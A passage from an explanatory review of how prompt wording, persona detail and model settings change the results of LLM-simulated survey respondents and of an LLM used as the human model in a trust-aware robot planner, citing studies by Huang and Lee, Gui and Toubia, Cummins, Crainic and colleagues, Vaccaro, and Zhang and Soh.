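The simple statistical model that Huang and Lee used for comparison was an ordered logit, a standard regression for ranked answers. It multiplies each trait by a weight learned from the data, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability for each answer. They fitted it on nine tenths of the respondents, predicted the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth each time until everyone had a prediction. It scored 0.34 on vaccine safety and 0.48 on confidence in the government.

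With the basic prompt, the language models scored between 0.14 and 0.43 and were reliably below the regression in four of six comparisons. The six traits therefore contained information about these answers that the language models often failed to use. But the regression had an advantage, because it learned from other respondents' answers to the same question and the language models received no such examples.

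The table shows how changes to the basic prompt affected predictions for the question about confidence in the government. A rise in kappa means the predictions matched individuals' answers better, and a fall in the Wasserstein distance means the predicted distribution of answers was closer to the actual one.

| Model | Change to the prompt | Weighted kappa | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
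| GPT-5.4-mini | Formal style | +0.057 | −0.074 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Party first | +0.161 | −0.085 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Both | +0.180 | −0.129 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Formal style | +0.078 | +0.038 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Party first | +0.122 | −0.088 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Both | +0.134 | −0.009 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Formal style | about +0.04 | −0.088 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Party first | +0.017 | −0.018 |
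| Gemini 3 Flash | Both | +0.073 | −0.065 |

Making both changes raised kappa in all three models, though Gemini's gain was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For GPT and Claude, most of the gain came from moving party to the front. Party is a strong clue to how people answered this question. In the sample, 70 percent of Democrats had a great deal of confidence in the government's oversight, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. Huang and Lee suggest that mentioning party first makes it more prominent, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

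On vaccine safety, where the parties differed less, no gain in kappa remained significant after correction, but the distributional fit still improved. Making both changes reduced the Wasserstein distance by 0.171 for GPT, 0.306 for Claude and 0.132 for Gemini.

### How agreement can rise while fit worsens

For Claude, the formal style raised kappa on the confidence question but moved the predicted distribution further from the real one. This increase in distance narrowly missed significance after correction when party came last, but averaged over all three party positions it was 0.036 and remained significant. Moving party to the front offset the increase, so Claude's fit did not worsen when Huang and Lee made both changes.

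The formula for weighted kappa explains part of this:

κ = 1 − MSE / D

MSE is the average squared difference between the predicted and real answers. D is the MSE expected after randomly shuffling the same predictions among the respondents. D equals the variance of the real answers, plus the variance of the predictions, plus the squared difference between the two averages. Kappa can therefore rise because the errors shrink or because D grows, for example when the predictions become more spread out.

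In an invented example, ten people answer the confidence question, where 1 means a great deal of confidence, 2 means only some and 3 means hardly any.

| Real answer | People | Predictions under wording A | Predictions under wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | one 1, three 2s | one 1, three 2s |
| 2 | 4 | four 2s | one 2, three 3s |
| 3 | 2 | two 2s | two 3s |

The model predicts five people's answers correctly with wording A and four with wording B. The MSE and the Wasserstein distance from the real answers both rise from 0.5 with wording A to 0.6 with wording B. But kappa increases from 0.24 to 0.56, because D rises from 0.66 to 1.36. With wording B, the model predicts too little confidence overall, but it separates trusting people from distrustful ones much better than with wording A, where it predicts the middle answer for almost everybody.

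With Claude, too, the formal style raised both kappa, by 0.046, and the MSE, by 0.017, averaged over the party positions. Across both questions and all three models, kappa rose in 23 of the 24 comparisons Huang and Lee examined. The MSE also rose in eight of those 23, so kappa alone cannot show whether a new prompt has made the errors smaller.

Distributional fit can also worsen when individual errors shrink, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in the total. For example, if a model's only mistake is to swap two people's answers, its predicted distribution is still perfect. A new prompt that corrects only one of those answers makes more predictions right but the distribution worse. This may be why the formal style slightly reduced Claude's average error but worsened its distributional fit when party came last.

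Because the formal prompt gives Claude a higher kappa than the basic one, researchers may prefer it for predicting which respondents distrust the government. The higher kappa is not a reason to choose it for estimating how many people distrust the government.

### Layout, tone and point of view

The formal style changed the layout, the tone and the point of view together. In a second round of tests, Huang and Lee combined each layout with each style of wording. On the confidence question, listing the traits as fields raised kappa by 0.102 for GPT and 0.063 for Claude, while the formal wording had no reliable effect on kappa. The list moved Claude's distribution 0.090 closer to the real answers, but the formal wording moved it 0.137 further away. Two other formal wordings also worsened Claude's fit, so the result did not depend on one phrasing.

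Huang and Lee then compared a formal prompt that addressed the model as "you" with one about "the respondent". Kappa changed by less than 0.04 in every case, but the third-person version moved the predicted distribution reliably further from people's answers in three of the six combinations of model and question, by as much as 0.112 for Claude on confidence in the government. The prompts also differed in the verb tense of the opening sentence, but neither difference adds information about the person, so this is wording sensitivity.

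Xu and colleagues found in July 2026 that third-person framing and the order of information changed the share of simulated people who chose COVID-19 vaccination, according to Huang and Lee. The changes differed between models, so a forecast of vaccine uptake may depend on both the model and whether the prompt asks about "you" or someone else.

The description of income also affected the results. Income in the original personas was in 2000 dollars but was not labelled as such. When Huang and Lee used the income bracket from the questionnaire instead, at least 80 percent of predictions stayed the same. On vaccine safety, though, this change to the casual prompt moved GPT's distribution 0.118 further from the real one and Claude's 0.132 closer. The bracket changed the wording but also corrected a misleading figure, because an income in 2000 dollars makes the person look poorer than they were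 if it is read as a 2022 income.

Prompt effects may also change over time. The formal style raised GPT's kappa on the confidence question by 0.057 in August 2026 and by 0.125 in October, although the model name was the same. The provider may have updated the model, or the difference may be run-to-run variation. Huang and Lee studied only two questions in one country, and they chose their main comparisons after a first look at the results, so the size of these effects needs testing on new respondents.

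### When one stated fact changes the unstated ones

Companies often want to know what would happen if one fact changed, such as a product's price. Gui and Toubia (2025) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that comparing a model's answers at different prices can be misleading, even when the prompts differ only in price.

In a real experiment, a researcher shows people randomly chosen prices. The shoppers, their past purchases and the prices of rival products already exist and do not depend on the price shown. A simulated shopper has only the details in the prompt, and the model must fill in the rest. The stated price is a clue to those missing details, so if cola is expensive, the model may assume that the rival brand is too, or that the shopper paid a high price last time.

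Gui and Toubia tested whether changing a product's price in the prompt also changes what a model assumes about the rest of the situation. They chose 40 supermarket products and gave each one 11 prices, from zero to twice its regular price. They asked GPT-4o-mini to fill in what the shopper had paid last time, what a competing product cost and how many days remained until the product expired. All three tended to rise with the stated price. These guesses are plausible for ordinary shops, where such things do vary together, but in an experiment they should not depend on a price that the researcher picked at random.

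Let D be the price, Y the decision to buy and U the unstated facts. An experiment measures the effect of setting the price, written do(D = d):

P(Y | do(D = d)) = Σ P(Y | d, u) P(u), summed over u

A prompt that simply mentions the price may instead lead the model to predict what shoppers do where that price happens to occur:

P(Y | D = d) = Σ P(Y | d, u) P(u | d), summed over u

The only difference is that P(u) becomes P(u | d), because the price, d, now changes the model's assumptions about everything else, u. Economists call this confounding. The price and the other assumptions change together, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the price.

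Suppose a company wants to know what happens if it raises the price of its cola from $8 to $10, when a rival cola costs $8 in half of all shops and $10 in the other half.

| | Own price $8 | Own price $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Would buy if the rival costs $8 | 50% | 20% |
| Would buy if the rival costs $10 | 70% | 40% |
| Average if the rival's price does not depend on the own price | 60% | 30% |
| Average if the model assumes an 80% chance that the prices match | 54% | 36% |

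The price rise actually reduces the company's demand by 30 percentage points, but the simulation predicts a drop of only 18. The simulated purchase rates are correct for each pair of prices, and the error comes entirely from the rival's assumed price.

Gui and Toubia compared their simulation with a survey of 991 people from a representative US sample, who said whether they would buy each product at a random price. People became less willing to buy as the price rose, but simulated demand first rose and then fell. This pattern remained when the price of zero, which may be rare in the model's training data, was excluded. The invented example makes demand look too insensitive to price, whereas GPT-4o-mini sometimes predicted more purchases at higher prices. Confounding could contribute to this predicted increase, but the model may also be poor at predicting purchases at unusual prices.

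### Adding more facts

The usual remedy for confounding is to hold other facts constant. When Gui and Toubia added demographic traits to the prompt, the demand curve became more realistic but still did not match people's. They then fixed the rival's price at $8.26, the regular price of a 12-pack of Coca-Cola. The simulated shoppers now bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it if it cost more. Real shoppers are less uniform, and many would not know what the rival costs. Mentioning a fact can make the model give it too much weight. Psychologists call this tendency focalism when it occurs in people.

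This creates a conflict between controlling a fact and keeping the situation realistic. In another test, Gui and Toubia added traits from real people's questionnaires to personas in stages and measured the average error in predicted purchase rates. With 14 demographic traits, the error was 22.5 percentage points. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced it to 9.7 points. Adding measures of risk aversion, financial literacy, personality and other characteristics, bringing the total to 30 traits, raised it to 19.3 points. A longer persona can therefore produce less accurate predictions than a shorter one, even when every added fact is true.

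A new price or trait changes the information in the prompt, so the resulting change in predictions is not wording sensitivity. Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it produces the same text for two questions with different correct answers. For example, "The product is priced at $10" could describe a price that a researcher set or one that a shopper happened to find. The model can give only one prediction for both, so it may be answering the wrong question even if it gives the same answer to every paraphrase.

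### Telling the model about the experiment

Researchers usually hide the design of an experiment from human participants, who might change their behaviour if they knew it. Gui and Toubia recommend revealing it to the model. In their prompt, they explain that the price is drawn uniformly at random between a stated minimum and maximum, and that the customer sees one price and does not know about the draw. If the model uses this information correctly, it will stop treating the price as evidence about the shop, and P(u | d) will equal P(u).

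The new prompt reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by 1 percent to over 60 percent. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini (trained it further) on the survey answers. Each fine-tuned model learned from three groups of products and predicted demand for a fourth. Some were also trained on Amazon purchase histories, which record what people bought but not what they decided against. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

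| Further training of GPT-4o-mini | Error with the ordinary prompt | Error with the design stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 39.7 |
| Survey answers, ordinary prompt | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Survey answers, design stated | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| Survey and Amazon data, ordinary prompt | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Survey and Amazon data, design stated | 14.5 | 12.0 |

Without further training, stating the design in the prompt still left an average error of almost 40 points, which is too large for setting prices. Training on real answers helped much more than stating the design. Stating the design helped most when the model had been trained on both the survey and the Amazon data, perhaps because it showed the model which kind of data was relevant.

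It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from explaining the experiment, because the new prompt also changes the model's role and states the price range. The ordinary prompt tells the model that it is a customer, while the new one tells it that it is an expert predicting a customer's behaviour. Huang and Lee's results show that a change of viewpoint can shift predictions by itself. The price range runs from zero to twice the regular price, so the model can infer the regular price from the midpoint, which makes it easier to judge whether another price is high. A control prompt with the expert role and the price range, but no mention of a random draw, would help separate these effects.

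The evidence is also narrow. All the models came from OpenAI, the task was buying groceries, and the human answers were stated intentions rather than actual purchases. Each person answered questions about 40 products, while the model saw one product per prompt. Describing the price as randomly drawn lets the model know that the price is unrelated to the shop, but not what the shop is like. To predict demand in one particular shop, a researcher still has to decide which facts to include, and the model may give those facts too much weight.

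## Studies that run many defensible prompts

Most of the experiments described so far change one or two features of a prompt and hold the rest constant. But a researcher who simulates a survey has to choose many features at once, and another researcher could reasonably choose each one differently. Some studies therefore run many or all of the reasonable combinations to see how much the results differ.

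### How a specification curve works

Social scientists developed this method for data from people. A dataset usually permits several reasonable analyses, which may differ in statistical method or in which respondents they include. The researcher lists the choices and the options for each, runs every combination, and plots the results from lowest to highest in a specification curve. A grid below the curve shows which options produced each result, so readers can check whether one option accounts for all the high or low values. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents analysed survey data on immigration and welfare in 4,392 ways, and no single choice separated the positive estimates from the negative ones.

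Researchers can analyse the same human answers in many ways, but each configuration of a simulation generates new answers, so their choices in a simulation study affect the data as well as the analysis.

### Two scales and 252 configurations

In the first of two studies, Cummins simulated 85 people who had completed two psychological scales. The Belief in a Just World scale has six statements about whether people get what they deserve. On the Gut Feelings scale, people rate their feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans, and the score is the difference between the two ratings.

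Cummins used nine models, each at two levels of reasoning effort or four temperatures, which gave 28 combinations of model and setting. Each combination was paired with three levels of persona detail (none, age and gender only, or a profile that added country, education, ethnicity, income and politics) and, at each level, three prompt layouts (all eight questions in one prompt, one prompt per scale, or one prompt per question). This made 28 × 3 × 3 = 252 configurations.

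Among the 85 people, the two scales correlated at 0.26, on a range from −1 to 1. In the simulations, the correlation ran from −0.40 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.21. These figures cover 232 configurations, because the other 20 produced too few usable answers or gave everybody the same score on a scale. The mean is close to the human value, but a researcher who runs only one configuration gets one correlation, which could be far from it.

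The four configurations below form a small specification curve. They all used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the detailed persona and one prompt per question, and differed only in temperature.

| Temperature | Simulated correlation between the scales |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.24 |

The last of these was the most accurate configuration. The correlation does not rise or fall steadily with temperature, so a researcher could not have worked out the best setting from the other three.

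Cummins also measured how well each configuration ranked the 85 people and how closely it matched the distribution of their scores. The correlation between simulated and real scores never exceeded 0.40 on the just-world scale or 0.22 on the gut-feelings scale. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average Wasserstein distance from the real just-world scores was 0.19, compared with 0.05 between random halves of the human sample. For gut feelings, the figures were 0.07 and 0.03.

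A configuration's success on one measure did not reliably predict its success on another. Configurations that ranked people more accurately on the just-world scale tended to be slightly worse at estimating the correlation between the scales. Those that matched the distribution of answers on one scale were not reliably better at matching it on the other. Huang and Lee similarly found that a prompt that improved agreement with individuals' answers worsened the fit to the overall distribution.

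### Separating wording from the other choices

The range from −0.40 to 0.78 combines the effects of model, temperature, persona detail and layout. It does not measure sensitivity to wording, because Cummins did not paraphrase the questions. Layout comes closest to changing only the form of the prompt, since the questions stay the same however the researcher divides them among prompts. But even layout can change the information available to the model, because a model that answers all eight questions together can make its later answers fit its earlier ones.

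Eta-squared (η²) is the share of the variation in a result that one choice explains. To calculate it, a researcher averages the results for each option and compares the variation between these averages with the total variation:

η² = Σ n_j (ȳ_j − ȳ)² / Σ (y_i − ȳ)²

Here y_i is the result of configuration i, ȳ is the mean of all results, and ȳ_j is the mean of the n_j configurations that use option j. Eta-squared is 0 if every option has the same mean and 1 if the choice of option fully determines the result.

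Cummins tested whether persona detail, model type (reasoning or not) and layout predicted five measures of accuracy. The table shows effect sizes as eta-squared, in percent, calculated from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks effects that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Measure of accuracy | Persona detail | Type of model | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
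| Ranking people, just world | 37* | 2 | 0 |
| Ranking people, gut feelings | 11* | 0 | 3 |
| Distribution, just world | 34* | 12* | 1 |
| Distribution, gut feelings | 0 | 8* | 7* |
| Correlation between the scales | 8* | 1 | 1 |

Persona detail predicted four of the five measures, and layout predicted only one. The largest effects therefore came from giving the model more information about the person, which should change its predictions.

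These percentages could understate how much layout matters. If one layout helps some models and harms others, the effects cancel in the averages and eta-squared is close to zero, even though layout affects every simulation. Cummins added these tests at a reviewer's request and examined each choice separately, so the results cannot show whether the effect of one choice depends on another.

### The check against sampling error

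The human correlation of 0.26 is only a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of 85 people, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.45. Cummins therefore split the people into random halves 1,000 times and used the correlation in one half to predict the correlation in the other. The median error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 when the simulations predicted the same correlations.

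By this test, a typical configuration did almost as well as data from about 42 real people. However, the test is too noisy to identify a good configuration, since with so many attempts some will come close by luck. At least one configuration beat the human half in 99.7 percent of the splits, although on average only 45 percent of configurations did.

The configuration that beat the human half most often, in 89 percent of splits, used GPT-5 nano with no persona and a separate prompt for each scale. Nothing in those prompts connected a simulated person's answers on the two scales, so the match was probably a coincidence.

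Sampling error in the human data cannot explain why the configurations differ, because they all simulated the same 85 people. Run-to-run variation could explain part of the difference, but the correlation still ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero, where output varies least between runs. Cummins did not measure how much a single configuration's results change when it is repeated, so the share due to chance is unknown.

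### Rerunning a published study

Cummins's second study returned to the work that popularised silicon samples. Argyle and colleagues had taken answers from the 2016 American National Election Studies, including people's age, church attendance, ideology and vote. They hid one of a person's answers at a time, gave GPT-3 the rest and asked it to predict the missing one. They then checked whether the predictions were related to the other answers in the same way as the real ones.

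They measured each relationship with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two answers are unrelated and 1 when one fully determines the other. They calculated it for every pair of questions, first in the real data and then in the simulated data. The correlation between the two sets of values shows how well the simulation reproduces the pattern of strong and weak relationships. This correlation was .72 for the original GPT-3 predictions.

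Cummins repeated the procedure for 500 of the respondents with 66 configurations, using four newer models. Only 53 configurations gave usable results for all the questions, because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Among those 53, the match to the human data ranged from r = .23 to r = .84, with a median of .58. When Cummins left out those three questions, all 66 configurations were usable and the range was wider, from .01 to .86.

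The best configuration scored .84, compared with .72 in the original study, but it was less accurate about the strength of the relationships. A simulation can put relationships in the right order and still make them too strong or too weak. In the best configuration, the simulated and real values of Cramér's V differed by .09 on average, compared with .05 in the original study. That configuration must also have produced complete answers for fewer than 100 of the 500 people, because no configuration with at least 100 complete cases scored above .78.

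This study varied the format of the persona more directly than the first study did. The prompt presented a person's answers as an interview, a short narrative or a bulleted list. Six of the ten best configurations used the narrative, two used the interview and two used the list. Format may have an effect, but ten configurations are too few to establish one, and Cummins did not calculate how much of the range came from format alone.

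Researchers also cannot rely on a configuration that worked elsewhere. GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5 with full information about the person performed best in the second study. In the first study, similar settings were worse than about three quarters of configurations at estimating the correlation between the scales. Newer models were not consistently better in either study, though the newest model tested dated from August 2025.

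### A stable direction and an exaggerated size

Some results hold across most of these choices. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh (2026) simulated answers to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They ran 600 configurations, which they call specifications, across six models. The configurations also varied in persona, question framing, temperature, number of worked examples, and the style of the standing instructions that precede the question.

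Simulated Democrats and Republicans differed in the right direction in 95 percent of specifications on two of the questions and 83 percent on the third. The threshold from a permutation test, which shuffles the data to show what chance would produce, was about 49 percent. A researcher who only wants to know which party favours a policy more would therefore get the right answer on these questions under most specifications.

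The size of the gap was much less accurate. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports the same fault using another measure, with party explaining 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones. The two findings are compatible. If the overall spread of answers stays the same, the share of variation that party explains grows with the square of the gap, so gaps 1.71 and 2.17 times the real size would multiply that share by about 2.9 and 4.7.

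A specification curve can therefore be nearly flat because every configuration makes the same mistake.

Crainic and colleagues also used eta-squared to compare the choices. On gun control, question framing explained 16.0 percent of the variance and the choice of model explained 6.5 percent. On the other two questions, the choice of model explained the most variance. A test of wording on one topic may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of wording on another. Whether the framing effect is an error depends on how real respondents would react to the same framings.

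### How a free choice of prompts can produce a result

The results of Cummins's first study could support opposite conclusions. In a sample of 85, a correlation beyond about 0.21 in either direction is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. One researcher could report the configuration with a correlation of 0.78 and conclude that people who believe in a just world have a stronger racial preference, while another could report the one at −0.40 and conclude the reverse. Both could describe the model, settings and prompt truthfully, and readers would have no reason to suspect the other result existed.

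Even when most specifications give the right direction, a researcher who tries several has a good chance of finding one that does not. Suppose a researcher picks ten of Crainic and colleagues' specifications at random. On the question where 83 percent of specifications had the right direction, the chance that at least one of the ten does not is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84 percent. On the questions where 95 percent did, the chance is about 40 percent.

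A researcher can bias a study towards its hypothesis without being dishonest, by rewriting the prompt until the answers look plausible. If the answers look plausible because they fit the hypothesis, the final prompt already favours it before the main study begins.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how selecting among specifications can even produce what looks like a robustness check. The example is anchoring, people's tendency to make estimates closer to a number they have just seen. Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the likely answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications. People typically score 0.3 to 0.6 on the anchoring index, but the models' scores ranged from below zero, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor,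 to above 1.

A researcher could pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring and present them as evidence that the effect is general. Those models would show the effect under those prompts, but they would appear to agree because the researcher had selected them that way. Some of the spread in Vaccaro's results comes from different questions and anchors rather than different wording. Vaccaro offers the exercise as an illustration, not as a measurement of anchoring in language models.

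### Preregistration

One response is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it widely after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro cites a large project in which 97 percent of the original studies found a statistically significant effect, but only 36 percent of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as one would expect if preregistration limits selective reporting.

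Researchers who use Vaccaro's template for experiments with language models must give the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt and the rules for handling refusals. They must also state how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. If they plan to test several wordings, they must list them all in advance and report every result.

John Horton and colleagues have objected that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Researchers can try only a few versions of an expensive experiment, but they can try hundreds of versions of a cheap simulation before registering one. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because nothing else discourages researchers from trying many versions. This is a persuasive argument for having a safeguard, but it doesn't make preregistration enforceable, because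 a researcher can still try many prompts, register the one with the preferred result and not report the others.

Registrations can also contain accidental errors. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compares simulated answers with a Korean media survey. Its registration, dated 3 July 2026, stated that the simulated answers did not yet exist. Readers know that this statement was inaccurate when filed only because the published paper corrects it.

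A prospective test is harder to game, because the researcher fixes the predictions before people answer the questions. The researcher cannot tune the prompt to match their answers, and the model cannot have seen them in training. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) combines this kind of test with preregistration.

Preregistering a single prompt prevents researchers from choosing a prompt because of its result, but the registered prompt is still only one of many defensible prompts. Vaccaro and Cummins therefore recommend registering a set of configurations, and Vaccaro also recommends registering how the results will be combined.

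Researchers still have to judge which specifications to include. Adding several similar prompts that all favour one answer raises the share of specifications with that answer. Including temperatures that produce nonsense can make the range of results look wider than it is among sensible configurations. If 95 percent of specifications support a finding, that figure is a share of the researcher's list, not the probability that the finding is true.

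Cummins also suggests using real answers to choose a configuration, then testing it on other people. In the first study, the configuration that best matched one half of the human sample predicted a correlation of 0.169, and the real value was 0.165. In the other half, it predicted −0.02, and the real value was 0.357. In the second study, with 500 people, the chosen configuration's match fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. These results suggest that the method needs a fairly large human sample, and Cummins asks why a researcher who has to collect one would not study those people instead.

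### Reporting standards

Another reply is to require researchers to report their methods. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) searched eight leading journals and found 27 papers that used language models to measure social concepts. Many left out details such as the exact prompt or the model version, and only four explained how the researchers extracted answers from the output. For 8 of the 50 measurement tasks, the researchers reported no attempt at validation. However, only two papers simulated survey participants and most of the others used models to label text, so the audit is weak evidence about how researchers report simulations.

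Crainic and colleagues propose a reporting standard for prompts. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader checklist, GUIDE-LLM. In the final round, 80 experts voted on which items every study should report, and an item needed more than two thirds of the votes to be required. All 80 voted to require the exact model version, and 98.8 percent voted to require the exact prompts. An explanation of the prompt's design received only 36.2 percent of the votes and a comparison with other models or methods 48.8 percent, so both became optional.

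Some of the experts said they voted against items they considered valuable because those items did not apply to every kind of study. That rule is sensible for a general checklist, but comparisons matter a great deal in simulated surveys. With the required items, another researcher could rerun the reported prompt, if the company still offers the same model, and then try alternatives. Vaccaro doubts that many reviewers would take the time to do so.

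The *GUIDE-LLM* instructions partly address the selective choice of prompts. Under them, researchers who refined their prompts should describe the changes and state whether they planned them or made them after seeing interim output. If researchers report this honestly, readers can see that they searched for a prompt. But a study can satisfy all 14 required items with a single prompt. Readers would then know exactly what the model received, but not whether an equally reasonable prompt would have reversed the result.

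## A language model as the human model in a robot planner

A prediction that depends on the wording of a prompt can do more harm when a robot acts on it. For example, if a language model predicts that a person will refuse a knife, a kitchen robot may treat offering one as safe. If the prediction is wrong, the person reaches for a knife that the robot is about to drop.

Engineers can train a human model on interaction data or write assumptions about people into it, for example that people act rationally on their beliefs. Such assumptions are hard to extend to everyday settings. In 2023, Zhang and Soh tested whether a language model could replace both the data and the assumptions. The language models they used are now old, but the study is still useful because it measured how the prompt affected plans as well as predictions.

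### How the planner uses the prediction

A planner compares the robot's possible actions by their expected reward. The reward is a score that the designer gives to each outcome. It often depends on how the person responds, so the planner needs a probability for each response. Zhang and Soh define the robot's best policy, the rule that picks an action in every situation, as

π* = argmax E[ Σ γ^t r(s_t, u_t^H, u_t^R, s_{t+1}) ], summed over time steps t

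Here s_t is the situation at step t, u_t^R is the robot's action, u_t^H is the person's action and r is the reward. The discount rate γ makes later rewards count for less. Calculating the expected reward E requires knowing how the person chooses actions, which is unknown. Zhang and Soh use the language model's prediction p(u^H | x) in place of this unknown, and add the action that the robot is considering to the prompt x.

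For one step, the value of a robot action is

Q(u^R) = Σ p(u^H | x) · [r + γV], summed over the person's possible actions

where V is the value of the best continuation from the resulting situation. The planner calculates these values by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it. This is practical here because the tasks involve few objects and end after a few turns.

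The planner chooses the action with the highest value, using the language model's probabilities as weights in the sum that gives each action's value. A paraphrase that changes these weights changes the robot's behaviour only if a different action then has the highest value.

### A prompt that made the model copy old answers

Before using a language model for planning, Zhang and Soh tested its predictions on 189 cases from an earlier study of trust in robots. Each participant had rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted a robot to do three tasks. They then watched it succeed or fail at two other tasks and rated their trust again. The language model received the first ratings and a description of the demonstrations, and predicted the second ratings.

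The two language models were text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 with 175 billion parameters, and FLAN-T5-XXL, with 11 billion. The average error was 0.158 for text-davinci-003, close to the 0.159 for a statistical model designed for these data, and 0.211 for FLAN-T5-XXL. Errors this small only make sense if the ratings were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so 0.211 is probably about 1.3 points on the seven-point scale.

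FLAN-T5 tended to predict that trust would not change, whatever the robot had done. Zhang and Soh suspected that the prompt's layout was the cause. The prompt gave each initial rating as a question followed by "Answer: 6" or another number, then described the demonstrations, and ended with the same kind of question and a blank answer. Researchers often use this format for solved examples that show a model what to do. If the model treats the initial ratings as solved examples, it would probably repeat the earlier answer when the question appears again.

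They rewrote the prompt to state the first ratings in sentences (for example, that the participant rated their trust as 5 out of 7) and then ask for the new rating in light of the demonstrations. The facts stayed the same, so any change in the predictions came from the wording. FLAN-T5's error fell from 0.211 to 0.165. The larger model's error barely changed, from 0.158 to 0.159, and the model became slightly worse at predicting whether a rating would be in the upper part of the scale.

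The result supports the copying explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new prompt presented the ratings differently and also changed the final question. Zhang and Soh also wrote the prompt after inspecting FLAN-T5's mistakes and tested it on the same cases, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

Copied trust would harm a planner more than the average error suggests. If the human model predicts that trust never changes, the planner finds no benefit in earning trust before a difficult task or reducing it before a dangerous one.

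### Small effects in a table-clearing task

The first planning test simulated a person and a robot clearing three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. The robot chose which object to remove next, and the person either let it proceed or picked up the object themselves. The robot earned 1 point for removing a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. It would have lost 4 points for failing with the can, 9 for the glass and none for a bottle. Any object the person picked up scored zero. The robot never failed, but the person did not know that, so the robot could fall short of the maximum 8 points only by choosing an order that left the person too distrustful to let it take an object.

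Zhang and Soh tried four prompts with each language model. One variation added to each past turn the model's own prediction of whether the person's trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Another asked whether the person would trust the robot with the next object, instead of what the person would do, and the planner assumed that a person who trusts the robot lets it proceed. The table gives the average score over 10,000 simulated runs.

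| Prompt | FLAN-T5 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.95 | 6.14 |
| Trust changes stated | 5.94 | 6.15 |
| Question about trust | 6.01 | 6.13 |
| Both | 6.10 | 6.17 |

These effects on planning were small. Changing the prompt changed FLAN-T5's score by 0.16 points, or 2 percent of the maximum, and the larger model's score by 0.04. Zhang and Soh give a margin of about 0.034 for each score, so the differences between the larger model's prompts may be due to chance. The variations are also more than paraphrases, since one adds a line of the model's own reasoning and the other asks a different question.

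With both variations, the larger model matched a planner that earlier researchers had built specially for this task. Both had an average score of 6.17, and with each the simulated person took the wine glass away from the robot in 35.2 percent of runs. They may well have produced the same plan, because the robot controls only the order of five objects, and human models with somewhat different probabilities can still lead to the same order.

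### A robot that fails on purpose

The second test dealt with over-trust. A person washes a spatula, an egg whisk, a pair of scissors and a knife, and can either let a robot arm pass each item or fetch it themselves. A good handover, with the clean handle towards the person, earns 1 point, while fetching the item earns zero.

The robot can pass everything except the knife, which it always drops. Dropping it loses 10 points and ends the session. Participants did not know this, so after the robot had passed three items perfectly, they would probably have accepted the fourth. The robot could reduce their trust by deliberately offering the dirty end of an item other than the knife, which loses 1 point.

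Zhang and Soh compared two plans. In the basic plan, which did not account for trust, the robot passed the spatula, whisk, scissors and knife in that order, without deliberate failures. The other plan used text-davinci-003 as the human model, with both variations from the table-clearing task. The robot again began with the spatula and whisk, but if the person accepted both, it deliberately failed on the scissors.

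The researchers recruited 65 people on their university campus and randomly assigned each to one of the plans. For safety, participants watched recorded videos of the robot and chose what to do at each turn, rather than handling real utensils.

With the basic plan, 21 of 33 people let the robot pass the knife. With the language-model plan, 9 of 32 did. The average score was −4.24 with the basic plan and −1.88 with the language-model plan, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042). The planner with this human model therefore did better than one that ignored trust. Zhang and Soh did not test a hand-written rule to fail on the scissors, which might have done as well.

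### When a paraphrase would reverse the plan

The rewards in the utensil task show how much a prediction has to change before the robot behaves differently. Suppose the person has accepted the scissors and the knife comes next. Let a be the chance that the person accepts the knife after a good handover of the scissors, and b the chance after a deliberate failure. Without discounting, the expected scores for the two remaining turns are

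good handover: 1 − 10a

deliberate failure: −1 − 10b

Failing on purpose leaves the robot 2 points worse off, because it loses 1 point instead of gaining 1. This is worthwhile only if −1 − 10b > 1 − 10a, or a − b > 0.2, so the deliberate failure has to lower the chance of accepting the knife by more than 20 percentage points.

In the invented example below, two paraphrases of the same prompt give predictions on either side of that threshold.

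| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the knife after a good handover | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts the knife after a deliberate failure | 55% | 65% |
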